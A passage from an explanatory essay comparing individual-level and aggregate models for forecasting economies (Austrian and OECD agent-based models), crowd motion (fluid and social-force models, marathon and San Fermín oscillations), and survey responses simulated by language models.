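| 4 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.78 | 0.77 | 1.36 |
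| 8 | 2.19 | 2.12 | 4.06 | 1.34 | 2.16 |
| 12 | 2.97 | 2.89 | 5.83 | 2.06 | 2.78 |

The agent-based model and the AR model were never more than 6% apart. The expectations equation may be one reason. When α is close to 1, everyone expects steady growth at a rate of about β, and firms that have enough workers, machines and credit raise their production by that amount. This largely produces the growth they expected, so a forecast from nine million agents can end up close to one from a simple equation.

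The agent-based model had about half the VAR's error after three years, but the AR did just as well, so this result mainly reflects a weak VAR. Poledna and colleagues note that VARs with too many coefficients tend to forecast poorly. *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi, 2013) found the same for the United States, with a three-variable VAR and a simple AR both beating a seven-variable VAR. No model was best throughout. For output growth, the AR usually did best one quarter ahead and the DSGE model two years ahead, while for inflation it was the other way around.

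The VECM had the smallest error for Austrian GDP at every horizon. A year ahead, its error was 42% smaller than the agent-based model's. The VECM also forecast exports better than the agent-based model at every horizon, but the agent-based model forecast inflation better.

For household consumption, the agent-based model's error was 16% larger than the AR's one quarter ahead and 20% smaller three years ahead. The DSGE model, which has a representative household, had lower errors than both at every horizon, and its three-year error was about half the AR's. A representative-household model also had the lowest consumption errors in the American test against a HANK model. For investment, the agent-based model was 4% to 7% worse than the AR. Its inflation errors were within 2% of the AR's. The agent-based model did much better than the DSGE model on interest rates, where the DSGE model's errors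 were two and a half to three times the AR's.

Few of these differences are statistically significant. At the three-year horizon, only 28 forecasts have known outcomes, and they overlap heavily. Even the agent-based model's large advantage over the VAR on GDP could be due to chance.

The agent-based model can also forecast each industry. For construction, its error was 24% lower than that of a VAR fitted to ten sectors one quarter ahead, and 8% to 10% lower at longer horizons. For real estate, its three-year error was 3.7 times the VAR's. Poledna and colleagues attribute this partly to the way official statistics estimate rents, which has little to do with how the simulated firms behave.

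All the models used revised data that forecasters would not have had at the time. This probably helped the agent-based model most, because Austria's input–output tables are published four to five years late. All 39 starting quarters also came before the agent-based model was published. Gürkaynak and colleagues warn that a true out-of-sample test begins only once a model exists, because its designers have already seen the earlier data. The Smets-Wouters model's forecasts often got worse relative to its rivals' after its designers had finished it.

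### When the forecaster knows future trade

Austria exports about half of what it produces, so a forecast of its GDP depends heavily on demand in other countries. The agent-based model predicts exports, imports and government spending with separate autoregressions and does not simulate foreign demand.

Poledna and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they gave the models the true future values of these three series. (The DSGE model received only exports and imports.) Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, but they show how well a model predicts the rest of the economy. They also make the task much easier, because

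GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

and the forecaster already knows three of the five terms.

With the three series as inputs, the AR's error for GDP three years ahead halved, from 2.89% to 1.44%, and the agent-based model's fell from 2.97% to 1.26%. The agent-based model's error was then 12% lower than the AR's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The VECM's error was 1.11%, and the DSGE model's was the lowest, at 0.97%. But the DSGE model's errors for household consumption were about three times the AR's, because the modelers could make its trade figures match the data only by adjusting household spending.

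A finance ministry might use such a conditional forecast to estimate what would happen if exports fell by 10%. The agent-based model has the practical advantage of breaking the effect down by industry and into wages, profits and taxes, with parts that add up to the total. This is a stronger reason to use the model than its small gain in accuracy for GDP.

### Thirty-eight countries and fewer agents

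The Austrian model led to several others. The Bank of Canada extended it into a model called CANVAS, which Hommes and colleagues described in 2022. They found its forecasts competitive with those of a VAR and a DSGE model. These are useful comparisons, but a VECM may be harder to beat, given how well one did in Austria.

Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, ran a more ambitious test on all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They added a housing market, more detailed lending, and households that differ in age, income, wealth and spending. In Poledna's model, past shortages limit a firm's plans. Wiese and colleagues considered this too restrictive, so they also changed how firms set production targets.

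Their forecasts covered GDP, inflation, household consumption, government consumption and investment over three years. In 33 of the 38 countries, the new model had lower errors on all five than both an AR model and Poledna's model. For each country and starting date, they also calculated *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two models account for the same data. 65% of these favored the new model over Poledna's.

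This is the best evidence so far that an agent-based model can forecast an economy better than a simple equation. The AR is a respectable baseline, since it matched the agent-based model in Austria and easily beat the VAR there on longer-range GDP forecasts. But a VECM would have been a harder test.

The result is weaker evidence about whether simulating every individual helps. The new model made better forecasts with much less detail. Each of its agents stands for 1,000 real people or firms, and it has 18 industries instead of 62. Wiese and colleagues changed the households, the markets and the calibration together, so the overall result doesn't show how much each change contributed. However, the seven parameters that mattered most for calibration all concern firms. Five affect production targets and two affect prices.

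### How much one table can predict

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) reduced the detail further. Its simulation has about 2,000 workers and starts from a single input–output table for 64 industries. New firms appear where there is unmet demand, and firms that run out of money close. About 340 firms eventually remain. The simulation then runs for another 12 months, and the simulated economy's growth over that period is the forecast for the following year. The simulation uses no past GDP series, and its agents form no expectations.

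For Austria from 2011 to 2019, the forecasts missed annual growth by an average of 1.22 percentage points. In five years that Jaraiz classes as non-crisis, the average miss was 0.42 points, close to the 0.48 reported for the Austrian research institute WIFO. But Jaraiz took WIFO's figure from earlier literature instead of scoring both sets of forecasts on the same years, and a forecaster can't know in advance which years will have no crisis.

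The full result also looks less impressive next to a simpler baseline. Austrian growth in those nine years ranged from about 0% to 3%, so guessing 1.5% every year would have missed by roughly 0.8 points on average, though choosing that number takes hindsight. The simulation overestimated growth by an average of 3.7 points in Germany and 2.8 in France. An input–output table shows which industries depend on which, but it evidently doesn't contain enough information to distinguish a fast-growing economy from a slow one.

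### Predicting the lockdown recession

Industry data are most useful when a shock hits some industries much harder than others. In the spring of 2020, governments closed restaurants and many shops while farms and banks kept working. The past GDP data used to fit forecasting equations contained no comparable event.

Pichler and colleagues forecast the British recession with a model that had one representative firm for each industry and no individual workers. They estimated how far the lockdown would reduce each industry's labor and the demand for its products, then followed the effects through supply chains. They predicted that GDP in the second quarter of 2020 would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019, compared with the official estimate of 22.1%.

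The production rule mattered a great deal. If industries had to use inputs in strictly fixed proportions, a steelmaker that normally buys some catering would have to stop production when the caterers closed. Pichler and colleagues asked industry analysts which inputs each industry needed to keep producing, and let production continue for a time without the others. This improved the description of industries without adding any people to the model.

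Poledna and colleagues used their full-scale model to make a similar forecast in April 2020. They estimated the shock to each industry from new unemployment claims, used trade forecasts from Oxford Economics, and assumed that about 65% of companies would use a government program that paid most of the wages of workers on reduced hours. The model predicted that Austrian GDP would fall by slightly more than 6% in 2020, and it fell by 6.6%. Unlike the 39 earlier tests, this forecast was made before the outcome was known. But it assumed that restrictions would end in mid-May, and Austria locked down again in November, so the forecast may have been close partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other.

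The British and Austrian forecasts covered different countries and periods, so we can't rank the two models by comparing their accuracy. But the forecasts show that it was possible to predict this recession without modeling individual people, if the forecaster had good estimates of what would happen in each industry.

### Too many free parameters

Critics have long objected that agent-based models have so many parameters and possible rules that a modeler can make them reproduce almost any data. Economists sometimes call this the "wilderness of bounded rationality," because people can depart from perfect rationality in countless ways. Earlier agent-based models of the economy were especially vulnerable to this criticism because their designers mostly checked whether they produced familiar patterns such as booms and recessions.

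Poledna and colleagues reduced this freedom by taking most parameters from official statistics and estimating a few others from past data. They did not adjust any parameters to improve the forecasts. They still had to choose the rules, such as how a firm's price and size affect its chance of attracting a customer, and they made rough assumptions about a few numbers. For instance, they set the number of foreign buyers at half the number of Austrian firms.

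Out-of-sample forecasts are a good test of this objection. The Austrian VAR, with its 72 coefficients, did badly on longer-range GDP forecasts, but the agent-based model did about as well as the AR, so the agent-based model's size did not ruin its forecasts. Wiese and colleagues estimated several parameters that Poledna's model had left fixed and made better predictions, which suggests that some free parameters help.

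However, good GDP forecasts don't prove that the model's rules for individuals are right, because different rules can produce the same total, as with Granovetter's rioters. The model's real estate forecasts were poor even though its GDP forecasts were competitive. Poledna and colleagues also did not test the model against the histories of actual firms or households.

### Where individual firms could matter

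The clearest way to measure what individuals contribute would be to run one of these models twice with the same accounts, once with all its agents and once with one firm per industry and one household per type. Without that comparison, the evidence is indirect. In Austria, the full simulation barely differed from an AR model, so there was little gain to explain. The 38-country model improved on it with one agent for every thousand people or firms. Pichler and colleagues needed to model only industries.

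Individual firms could matter more in a financial crisis. Suppose that ten firms have net worths of $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million, and that a recession costs each of them $3.5 million. The average net worth falls from $5.5 million to $2 million, so a firm with the average net worth would survive. But the three weakest firms go bankrupt, their workers spend less, and the banks that lent to them have less to lend to others. A model with one average firm would miss these bankruptcies, though a group model that sorted firms by net worth could capture much of what happens.

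The Austrian forecasts from 2010 to 2019 were a poor test of this possibility, because they began after the financial crisis and ended before the pandemic. Poledna and colleagues report that, without large outside shocks, their simulated economy usually settles into steady growth with moderate fluctuations. They suggest testing the model on the years before 2008, but they could not do so because the industry classification changed between 2009 and 2010.

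## Crowds treated as fluids and as walkers

A camera above a town square can record everyone's position many times a second. Economists have no such record of firms and households, so crowds allow a more direct test of how much individual detail a prediction needs. A *continuum model* is an aggregate model that treats the crowd as a fluid, with a density and velocity that vary from place to place. An agent-based model moves each walker separately. Physicists have used continuum models, which have no rules for individuals, to predict how thousands of marathon runners move and to explain dangerous oscillations in a packed square. But a driverless car can't use one to predict whether the person at the curb will step into the road.

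### People as a fluid

In the 1970s, L. F. Henderson compared pedestrian flows with the equations for ordinary fluids. His model assumed that walkers conserve energy and momentum when they meet, as gas molecules do. *Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds* calls this assumption unrealistic. A walker who stops to let someone pass does not make that person go faster.

Roger Hughes's continuum theory of 2002 starts from a safer principle, that people don't appear or vanish:

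∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρv) = 0

Here ρ is the number of people per square meter and v is their velocity. The second term is the rate at which people leave a small area minus the rate at which they enter it. If more enter than leave, the density rises.

Hughes then assumed that walking speed depends only on density, and that people take the quickest route to their destination:

v = −f(ρ) ∇φ / |∇φ|, with |∇φ| = 1/f(ρ)

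The function f(ρ) is the walking speed at density ρ, and φ is the time needed to reach the destination if densities stay as they are. People walk in the direction that reduces φ fastest. Hughes also let them accept a longer trip to avoid dense areas. Everyone in this model knows how crowded every route is, which is more plausible for commuters in a familiar station than for visitors looking for an emergency exit.

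Suppose people walk at 1.3 meters per second when alone, slow down linearly as density rises, and stop at five people per square meter, so that f(ρ) = 1.3 × (1 − ρ/5). The number of people who pass each second, per meter of a corridor's width, is ρ × f(ρ). This flow is 1.04 at a density of one, peaks at 1.63 at a density of 2.5, and falls back to 1.04 at a density of four. A corridor four meters wide can therefore carry at most 6.5 people per second. If eight arrive each second, the queue grows by 90 people a minute.

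The same rule explains why jams move backward. A small change in density travels at 1.3 × (1 − 2ρ/5) meters per second. At a density of four, that is −0.78, so the change moves toward the back of the crowd at 0.78 meters per second while everyone is still shuffling forward.

### People as walkers

The best-known model of individual walkers dates from 1995. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, gave each person an equation of motion:

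acceleration = (v₀e − v)/τ + pushes from other people + pushes from walls + attractions + random variation

In this equation, v is the person's current velocity, v₀ is their preferred walking speed, and e is the direction to their destination. The relaxation time τ, set at half a second, determines how quickly they return to their preferred velocity after an interruption. The pushes represent a person's motivation to slow down or turn, not physical forces, and the attractions represent the pull of things like friends and shop windows.

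Helbing and Molnár drew preferred speeds from a bell curve with a mean of 1.34 meters per second and a standard deviation of 0.26. With their values, a person standing r meters away produces a push of

7 × e^(−r/0.3) meters per second squared

In the model, another person repels a walker with an acceleration of 0.25 meters per second squared at a distance of one meter and 1.3 at half a meter, compared with the roughly 2.7 at which an average walker accelerates from a standstill. Someone outside the walker's field of view has half the effect, and a moving person also repels others from the space needed for that person's next step.

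When two streams of simulated people met on a walkway ten meters wide, they formed about four lanes, each moving in one direction. The number of lanes grew in proportion to the walkway's width, by roughly one for every three meters. At a narrow door, one group streamed through until pressure from the other side stopped it and the direction reversed. No simulated walker planned these patterns. They came from the pushes alone, because the simulations left out the attractions and the random variation in behavior.

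### From walkers to a fluid

A modeler can derive a continuum model from a model of walkers by averaging in steps, as *A hierarchy of heuristic-based models of crowd dynamics* (2013) does. The first step replaces the list of walkers with a function F(x, v, t), the density of people at place x with velocity v at time t. This step discards the walkers' identities and usually also involves a mean-field approximation of each walker's neighbors.

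Adding up F over all velocities gives the density ρ, and the conservation law follows exactly. But the equation for the average velocity depends on how much people's velocities vary around that average, and the equation for that variation depends on still finer details. The modeler has to end this chain with an assumption, such as that everybody at the same place has the same velocity, or that directions scatter around the average in a fixed pattern. The 2013 paper also derives a version in which walkers reach a local balance, which it compares to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone. Hughes's equations are simpler than all of these because in them velocity adjusts to density instantly.

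The information a fluid model loses depends on the crowd. If 50 people walk east through a hall and 50 walk west at the same speed, their average velocity is zero, so a fluid with one velocity at each point would stand still. Using two fluids, one for each direction, fixes this and produces a group model that classes people by destination.

A fluid model with a single speed also leaves out differences in how fast people walk. If one of Helbing and Molnár's walkers is a standard deviation slower than average and another is a standard deviation faster, they will be 312 meters apart after ten minutes on an empty path, while the fluid model keeps them together. In a packed crowd, the faster walker can't get past, so high density removes much of the individual variation that the fluid model ignores.

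### Marathon runners waiting to start

Marathon start areas come close to ideal conditions for a continuum model. Runners gather in corrals, and a line of staff leads each group toward the start, repeatedly walking and stopping. Bain and Bartolo (2019), in *Dynamic response and hydrodynamics of polarized crowds*, treated these starts as an experiment because the staff disturb the front of the crowd in the same way each time. They filmed corrals at the Chicago marathons of 2016 and 2017 and at races in Paris and Atlanta in 2017. The Chicago corral was 200 meters long and 20 meters wide, according to The London Economic, and the races had about 150,000 runners in total.

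Each time the staff moved or stopped, a wave of changing speed and density traveled back through the runners. *A model for describing the hydrodynamics of crowds* (2019), a press release from the French research agency CNRS, reports that the waves traveled at a little over one meter per second. Their speed hardly varied between groups, races or countries. A runner at the back of the Chicago corral would therefore start moving about three minutes after the front row. The waves didn't weaken as they traveled, whereas sideways movements died out within a few meters.

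Bain and Bartolo then looked for the simplest equations that would produce such waves. They treated density and velocity as continuous and relied on conservation laws and symmetry, without assuming how a runner reacts to the person in front. Runners' behavior still matters, but only through quantities measurable for the whole crowd, such as the speed of the waves. They used measurements from Chicago in 2016 to help predict the flow of thousands of runners in Paris the next year. In *The physics of fluids explains how crowds of marathon runners move*, Conover reports successful tests at two other locations, suggesting that the theory also correctly predicted the motion in Atlanta.

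This is a true test on new data, with a different crowd in a different country. It is also an easy case for a fluid model. Conover points out that marathon crowds are special because everyone is going the same way. The staff also hold back the fastest runners, so differences in ability have little effect until the race begins.

An agent-based model can produce the same kind of wave. Jena and Mishra (2023), in *Polarised crowd in motion*, simulated between 500 and 7,000 runners who push forward and repel anyone they touch. Waves moved backward at a constant speed regardless of the number of runners, and sideways fluctuations stayed small, as in the real races. When the simulation left out the line of staff at the front, which no race organizer had tried, the waves were weaker but otherwise similar. The simulated runners had no lasting differences, because the model drew a new step size for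 each runner at every moment, so the results support Bain and Bartolo's decision to leave individual differences out.

Race organizers can use continuum models for practical decisions too. Because athletes in a race all move in the same direction, Treiber (2014), in *Crowd Flow Modeling of Athletes in Mass Sports Events*, modeled the crowd in one dimension, distance along the course. After calibrating and checking the model on data from a German half marathon and a Swedish ski race, Treiber simulated a change to the German course that would keep a jam from overloading a bridge, a decision that depends on how many people are on the bridge rather than who they are.

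### Oscillations at San Fermín

The opening ceremony of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, Spain, packs more than 5,000 people into a square about 50 by 20 meters. The crowd has no leader, and the people in it aren't trying to get anywhere. For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) filmed the square from nearby buildings in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They measured density by detecting heads and velocity by tracking how the image shifted.

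The average density rose steadily to almost six people per square meter by the time the ceremony began, and some spots reached nine. The crowd moved only slightly until about 30 minutes before the ceremony, when the density passed 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square meter. Then groups of hundreds of people abruptly began to move together, with no signal to guide them.

The movement looked chaotic but had a regular period of about 18 seconds, far longer than a step or any other body movement. People moved in rough circles rather than swaying back and forth, and clockwise and anticlockwise motion were equally common.

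Local speed had no correlation with local density in this crowd, so the rule at the center of Hughes's model doesn't apply. Gu and colleagues used a different continuum theory, which balances the forces on the crowd:

dv/dt = −γv + p − ku

dp/dt = −γ_p p + γ_p βv − α(p × v) × p

Here u is how far the crowd has moved from its resting position, v is its velocity, and p is the push of people's feet against the ground. In the equation for v, friction slows the crowd at a rate γ, and the walls and packed bodies push it back with stiffness k.

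The equation for p produces the circles. If the crowd drifts east, the term with β turns people's push toward the east as well, which strengthens the drift. Gu and colleagues compare this to a windsock. The term with α, which they compare to a weathercock, turns the push away from the direction of motion. As the crowd's velocity follows the push, the push keeps turning, so the crowd moves in a circle. If β is too small, friction and confinement keep the crowd where it is.

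Gu and colleagues chose these terms by symmetry. The equation for p must work the same way in every direction, must not favor left or right turns, and must not depend on where in the square people are. Simulations of the equations reproduced the sudden start of the oscillations, their nearly constant speed and the equal mix of turning directions. This is a strong result for a model that has no individuals and uses a mean-field approximation for the whole crowd. But the theory's threshold is a value of β, not a density, so the figure of four people per square meter comes from the footage. Predicting the threshold density for a different kind of crowd would require knowing how β depends on density in that crowd.

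The theory also predicts that narrower crowds oscillate faster. After the ceremony began, security staff split the 23-meter-wide crowd into two halves, each about ten meters wide, and both oscillated faster. If the period is proportional to the width, as the data suggest, it would fall from 18 seconds to about eight.

### The Love Parade footage

In 2010, a crush at the Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, killed 21 people. Earlier researchers had described the crowd's motion before the crush as turbulence or swaying. Gu and colleagues analyzed public video of the crowd, which had a density of about eight people per square meter, and found the same circular oscillations as in Pamplona. The space was 11 meters wide, and the frequency of the oscillations fitted the relationship between width and period.

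Researchers have proposed watching for oscillations in a crowd's movement with ordinary surveillance video. The oscillations become detectable while people are still moving less than the width of a body, and the method doesn't require tracking individuals. Gu and Guiselin report in *The movements of a crowd are not chaotic but predictable* that the oscillations appeared in Duisburg just before the accident.

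The oscillations are therefore a possible warning sign, but they can't yet be used to forecast disaster. The Pamplona crowd oscillated in every year that the team filmed, so an alarm triggered by oscillations would have sounded each time, yet no accidents have ever been reported at the ceremony. Gu and Guiselin attribute the lack of accidents to the ceremony's short duration and to people knowing the risks. One disaster is also too few to show how often oscillations come before a crush. More evidence will be slow to arrive because, as *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) notes, it is hard to collect data from dense crowds.

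Models of individuals may help explain where the push p comes from. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) simulates each person as a body and legs that can get out of step. When people move slowly and lose their balance at twice the rate they recover it, the whole crowd begins to circle about once every 12 seconds. This gives a plausible physical cause for the oscillations, which the continuum theory doesn't try to provide. A safety officer can detect the oscillations without knowing their cause.

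### Time until collision

People in a sparser crowd have room to choose their path, so their reactions to one another matter more. In the social force model, these reactions depend mainly on distance. Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy (2014), in *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions*, tested this idea on 1,146 recorded paths from outdoor areas and 354 from dense crowds passing through bottlenecks.

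They measured how often pairs of people were a given distance apart, and divided this by how often it would happen if people ignored one another. They estimated the second figure by pairing people who had walked through the same place at different times. A ratio well below 1 means people avoid being that distance apart.

If distance controlled avoidance, the ratio at a given distance would be the same for all pairs. Instead, it depended heavily on how fast two people were approaching each other. The differences disappeared when Karamouzas and colleagues replaced distance with τ, the time until the two would collide if neither changed course. (This τ is unrelated to the relaxation time in the social force model.) The strength of the interaction, which they express as an energy, followed

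E(τ) = (k/τ²) × e^(−τ/τ₀)

where k sets the units and τ₀ is about three seconds. A collision one second away therefore has 5.6 times the energy of one two seconds away.

A force based on distance alone mispredicts how strongly pedestrians react to each other. Two people four meters apart, each half a meter wide and each walking straight toward the other at 1.3 meters per second, will collide in about 1.3 seconds, so they react strongly. Two friends walking side by side are much closer together, but they hardly react because they will not collide.

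Simulated walkers who followed the new law formed lanes, crowded into arches around narrow exits, and slowed down as density increased, as real people do. But Helbing and Molnár's walkers had also formed lanes. As with the rioters and the Austrian firms, very different individual rules can produce the same collective pattern, so researchers needed data on pairs of people to tell which rule was better. Karamouzas and colleagues warn that the new law may fail in extremely dense crowds, where people have too little time to react. Gu and colleagues needed no individual rule for such crowds.

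### When lanes form and break down

Continuum models can also produce lanes, even though lanes arise from people dodging one another and so seem to call for a model of individuals. In *A Class of Non-Local Models for Pedestrian Traffic* (2011), a crowd that starts out uniform splits into several lanes, although the model represents the crowd only as a density. People in the model respond to the density in the area around them instead of at a single point.

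Later work used such averages to predict patterns that nobody had reported. *Lane nucleation in complex active flows* (Bacik, Bacik and Rogers, 2023) presents a theory for low densities that derives how likely lanes are to form from how people sidestep when they meet. The theory predicts that lanes will tilt if people prefer to dodge to one side, and that they will curve where two streams cross and have to leave through narrow exits. According to Science News Explores' *Math explains why dense crowds form surprisingly orderly lines*, the curved lanes should be parabolas if one exit is narrow and ellipses if both are. Experiments with volunteers confirmed the tilted lanes and the curved ones, which three decades of research on lanes had missed.

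Bacik and colleagues then asked when lanes break down. People crossing a street from opposite sides form lanes if they walk more or less straight ahead, but people crossing a busy plaza in every direction don't. *Order–disorder transition in multidirectional crowds* describes a continuum theory in which crowds become disordered once people's directions differ by more than a certain amount. The threshold depends on how people move to avoid collisions. Agent-based simulations and experiments with people agreed with the prediction.

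Individual differences are essential here because they determine whether lanes form. But predicting lanes requires knowing only how widely people's walking directions vary, much as the epidemic models used k to describe variation in infectiousness. In MIT's *Mathematicians uncover the logic behind how people walk in crowds*, Bacik explains that one can predict whether lanes will form without detailed knowledge of everyone in the crowd. A planner could use such a prediction to decide whether to mark a crossing so that people walk straight across.

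### Predicting one person's path

A robot or a driverless car has a different problem, because it has to avoid particular people. The usual baseline is the *constant-velocity model*, which assumes that a person will keep walking in the same direction at the same speed:

future position = current position + velocity × time

For someone walking at 1.3 meters per second, a straight-line prediction gives a point 5.2 meters ahead after four seconds. If the person veered off by ten degrees at the start, the prediction is wrong by 0.9 meters. If they immediately turned 90 degrees at a corner, it is wrong by 7.4 meters.

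Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) found in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* that this simple baseline could outperform the best neural networks of the time, even though the networks had more information, including each person's earlier movements and the positions of other people. Schöller and colleagues concluded that the earlier movements were irrelevant and that interactions between people were too complex to predict. The networks had also learned the layout of the places in their training data, which made them worse at predicting paths elsewhere.

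Two people on a collision course will probably avoid each other, but either may step left or right. That uncertainty doesn't contradict the law that Karamouzas and colleagues found. Helbing and Molnár included random variation in their equation partly for such cases.

Knowledge of a place can help a model predict how people will walk there. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) describes a model that learned common routes, and the points where they divide, from recorded paths. On paths held out from training, its predictions included the person's final destination 95% of the time, compared with 39% for a baseline that assumed constant velocity. The comparison favored the learned model because a straight line can't follow a route around a corner, and because the learned model could predict several possible destinations while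 the baseline gave one. Such a model could still help a robot that works in one station, if its owner has recorded enough people walking there, but not a car entering an unfamiliar street.

Both results are more than six years old, so they are better evidence of which information helps than of how accurate learned models are now. They also show why a single best guess can mislead. If half the people at a T-junction turn left and half turn right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is straight ahead, into the wall. A car needs the probability of each path, especially the one that crosses its own.

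The social force model doesn't solve this problem, because it takes each person's destination and preferred speed as inputs. That is reasonable for a simulated evacuation, where everyone is heading for an exit. On a street, a pedestrian's destination is usually the main thing the car needs to predict.

### Density, direction and numbers

Fluid models suit dense crowds partly because a small area holds enough people to average over. If people are scattered at random, measuring density to within about 10% takes an area containing around 100 people. At the six people per square meter reached in Pamplona, that area is 17 square meters, and the square contains about 60 such areas. At the 0.27 per square meter in the outdoor recordings that Karamouzas and colleagues used, the area is 370 square meters, and the same square would contain fewer than three. A fluid model of such a sparse crowd has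 almost nothing to average over at any one moment, but it can still predict what usually happens over many hours or repeated experiments, which is how a theory for low densities could predict lanes.

Density also changes which facts about people matter. Cordes, Schadschneider and Nicolas (2023), in *Dimensionless Numbers Reveal Distinct Regimes in the Structure and Dynamics*, distinguish crowds in which people arrange themselves based on distance from crowds in which they do so based on the time until collision. A model of walkers that works on a quiet sidewalk may therefore need different rules in a packed station.

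A shared direction matters as much as density. A fluid model needed only one velocity for the marathon corrals, but it needs two for opposing streams. When people head in many directions, the modeler must track them all, and the advantage over simulating individual walkers shrinks. Larger crowds favor the fluid model. A crowd of 6,000 has about 18 million pairs of people, and although a simulation of walkers can save time by checking only near neighbors, its computation still grows with the crowd. The computation in a fluid model depends on the size of the area and how finely the modeler divides it.

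The choice of what to predict can override all of this. Helbing and Molnár's formula gives about eight lanes on a walkway 20 meters wide, whoever is walking there. To predict which lane one commuter will join, a forecaster would need to know where that person entered, where they are going, and who was in the way.

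## Language models that predict how groups respond

Simulated pedestrians follow rules that researchers wrote, but nobody has comparable rules for how people will react to a vaccination message or a new tax. Some researchers therefore use language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of human writing. These models can often predict which of several messages will change people's answers most. They are worse at predicting the size of the change, and they exaggerate differences between groups. To estimate how a population will answer a question, it also seems better to ask the model for the probability of each answer than to have it pick one answer for every simulated person.

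### Making a synthetic sample

A *synthetic respondent* is a language model prompted to respond to a survey or experiment as a person would. The prompt contains a *persona*, a description of the person, such as a 42-year-old conservative Black woman who lives in a city. To make a synthetic sample, a researcher writes personas that match the population's mix of ages, incomes and political views, has the model answer the question as each persona, and averages the answers.

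To simulate an experiment, the researcher adds a message to only some of the prompts. If 56% of the personas given the message support a policy, compared with 50% of the others, the predicted effect is six percentage points.

Having a language model answer as one person at a time is a kind of agent-based modeling in which the agents never interact. The travelers in Bierlaire's city didn't interact either, and modeling six income classes gave the same total as simulating 200,000 people. So a language model may not need to answer as individuals to predict how a group responds.

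*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea of "silicon samples" to Argyle and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that language models prompted with demographic details could reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues found that such samples could misrepresent how much opinions vary in the whole population and within groups. Later studies support both findings.

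### Predicting the results of experiments

In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They used GPT-4 to simulate how representative samples would respond to each version of an experiment, and took the differences between versions as the predicted effects.

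The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for 476 effects in a slightly different version of the archive. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. Combining the two kinds of forecast worked better than using either alone, according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology.

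Many of the studies were published after GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlation remained high for those that had not been posted online by then either. This suggests that GPT-4 did not do well simply because its training data included the results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well. That makes the result easier to check, since a company can change or retire a model like GPT-4 without notice.

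Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 *megastudies*, which each compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Megastudies may be harder to predict because their treatments often resemble one another. Telling a strong message from a useless one is easier than ranking 25 sensible ways of reducing hostility between political parties.

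The predicted effects were also too large, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If every prediction were exactly twice the real effect, the correlation would be perfect, but the errors would be as large as those from predicting zero effect for every treatment.

With an imperfect correlation, the predictions can be worse than that baseline. Suppose that real effects average zero, as do the predictions, and that the predictions are k times as spread out. Then

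squared error of the predictions / squared error of predicting no effect = k² − 2rk + 1

where r is the correlation. With r = 0.85 and k = 2, the ratio is 1.6. Multiplying every prediction by r/k, or 0.425, reduces it to 0.28. A single correction factor can therefore turn a forecast that is worse than nothing into a very good one. The difficulty is that the factor has to come from past experiments and may not suit the next one. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, report that the exaggeration in earlier studies ranged from two to ten times, and that models got the direction of significant effects wrong in 10% to 32% of cases.

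Language models also seem to have more trouble predicting interactions, where an effect depends on another factor, as when a message works only on young people. *The AI interviewer* describes a simulation of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A model can predict the average effect correctly even if it is wrong about who responds to the treatment.

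### One answer or a distribution

Predicting an average effect may not require simulated people. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for those of GPT-3.5, an earlier model. The study covered only one experiment and didn't compare these forecasts with those from a sample of simulated people.

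Chen and colleagues made a closer comparison, using survey questions instead of experiments. They took ten questions from the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in their data. Four language models received the profiles of real respondents in two kinds of prompt:

- The *single-answer prompt* gives a demographic profile and a question, and has the model predict which option this specific person would choose.
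- The *distribution prompt* gives the same profile and question, and has the model estimate the probability of each option.

Both prompts describe one person, but the distribution prompt in effect treats everyone with the same profile as a class, like each of the six income classes in Bierlaire's city.

Chen and colleagues combined the answers for each question and measured their distance from the real ones by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

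JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p is the share of real people who chose an option, q is the predicted share, and m is the average of the two. The sums run over all options. A score of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. If 70% of people say yes to a question, a prediction of 80% scores 0.01, 95% scores 0.085, and 100% scores 0.17.

| Model | US, single answer | US, distribution | World, single answer | World, distribution |
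|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |
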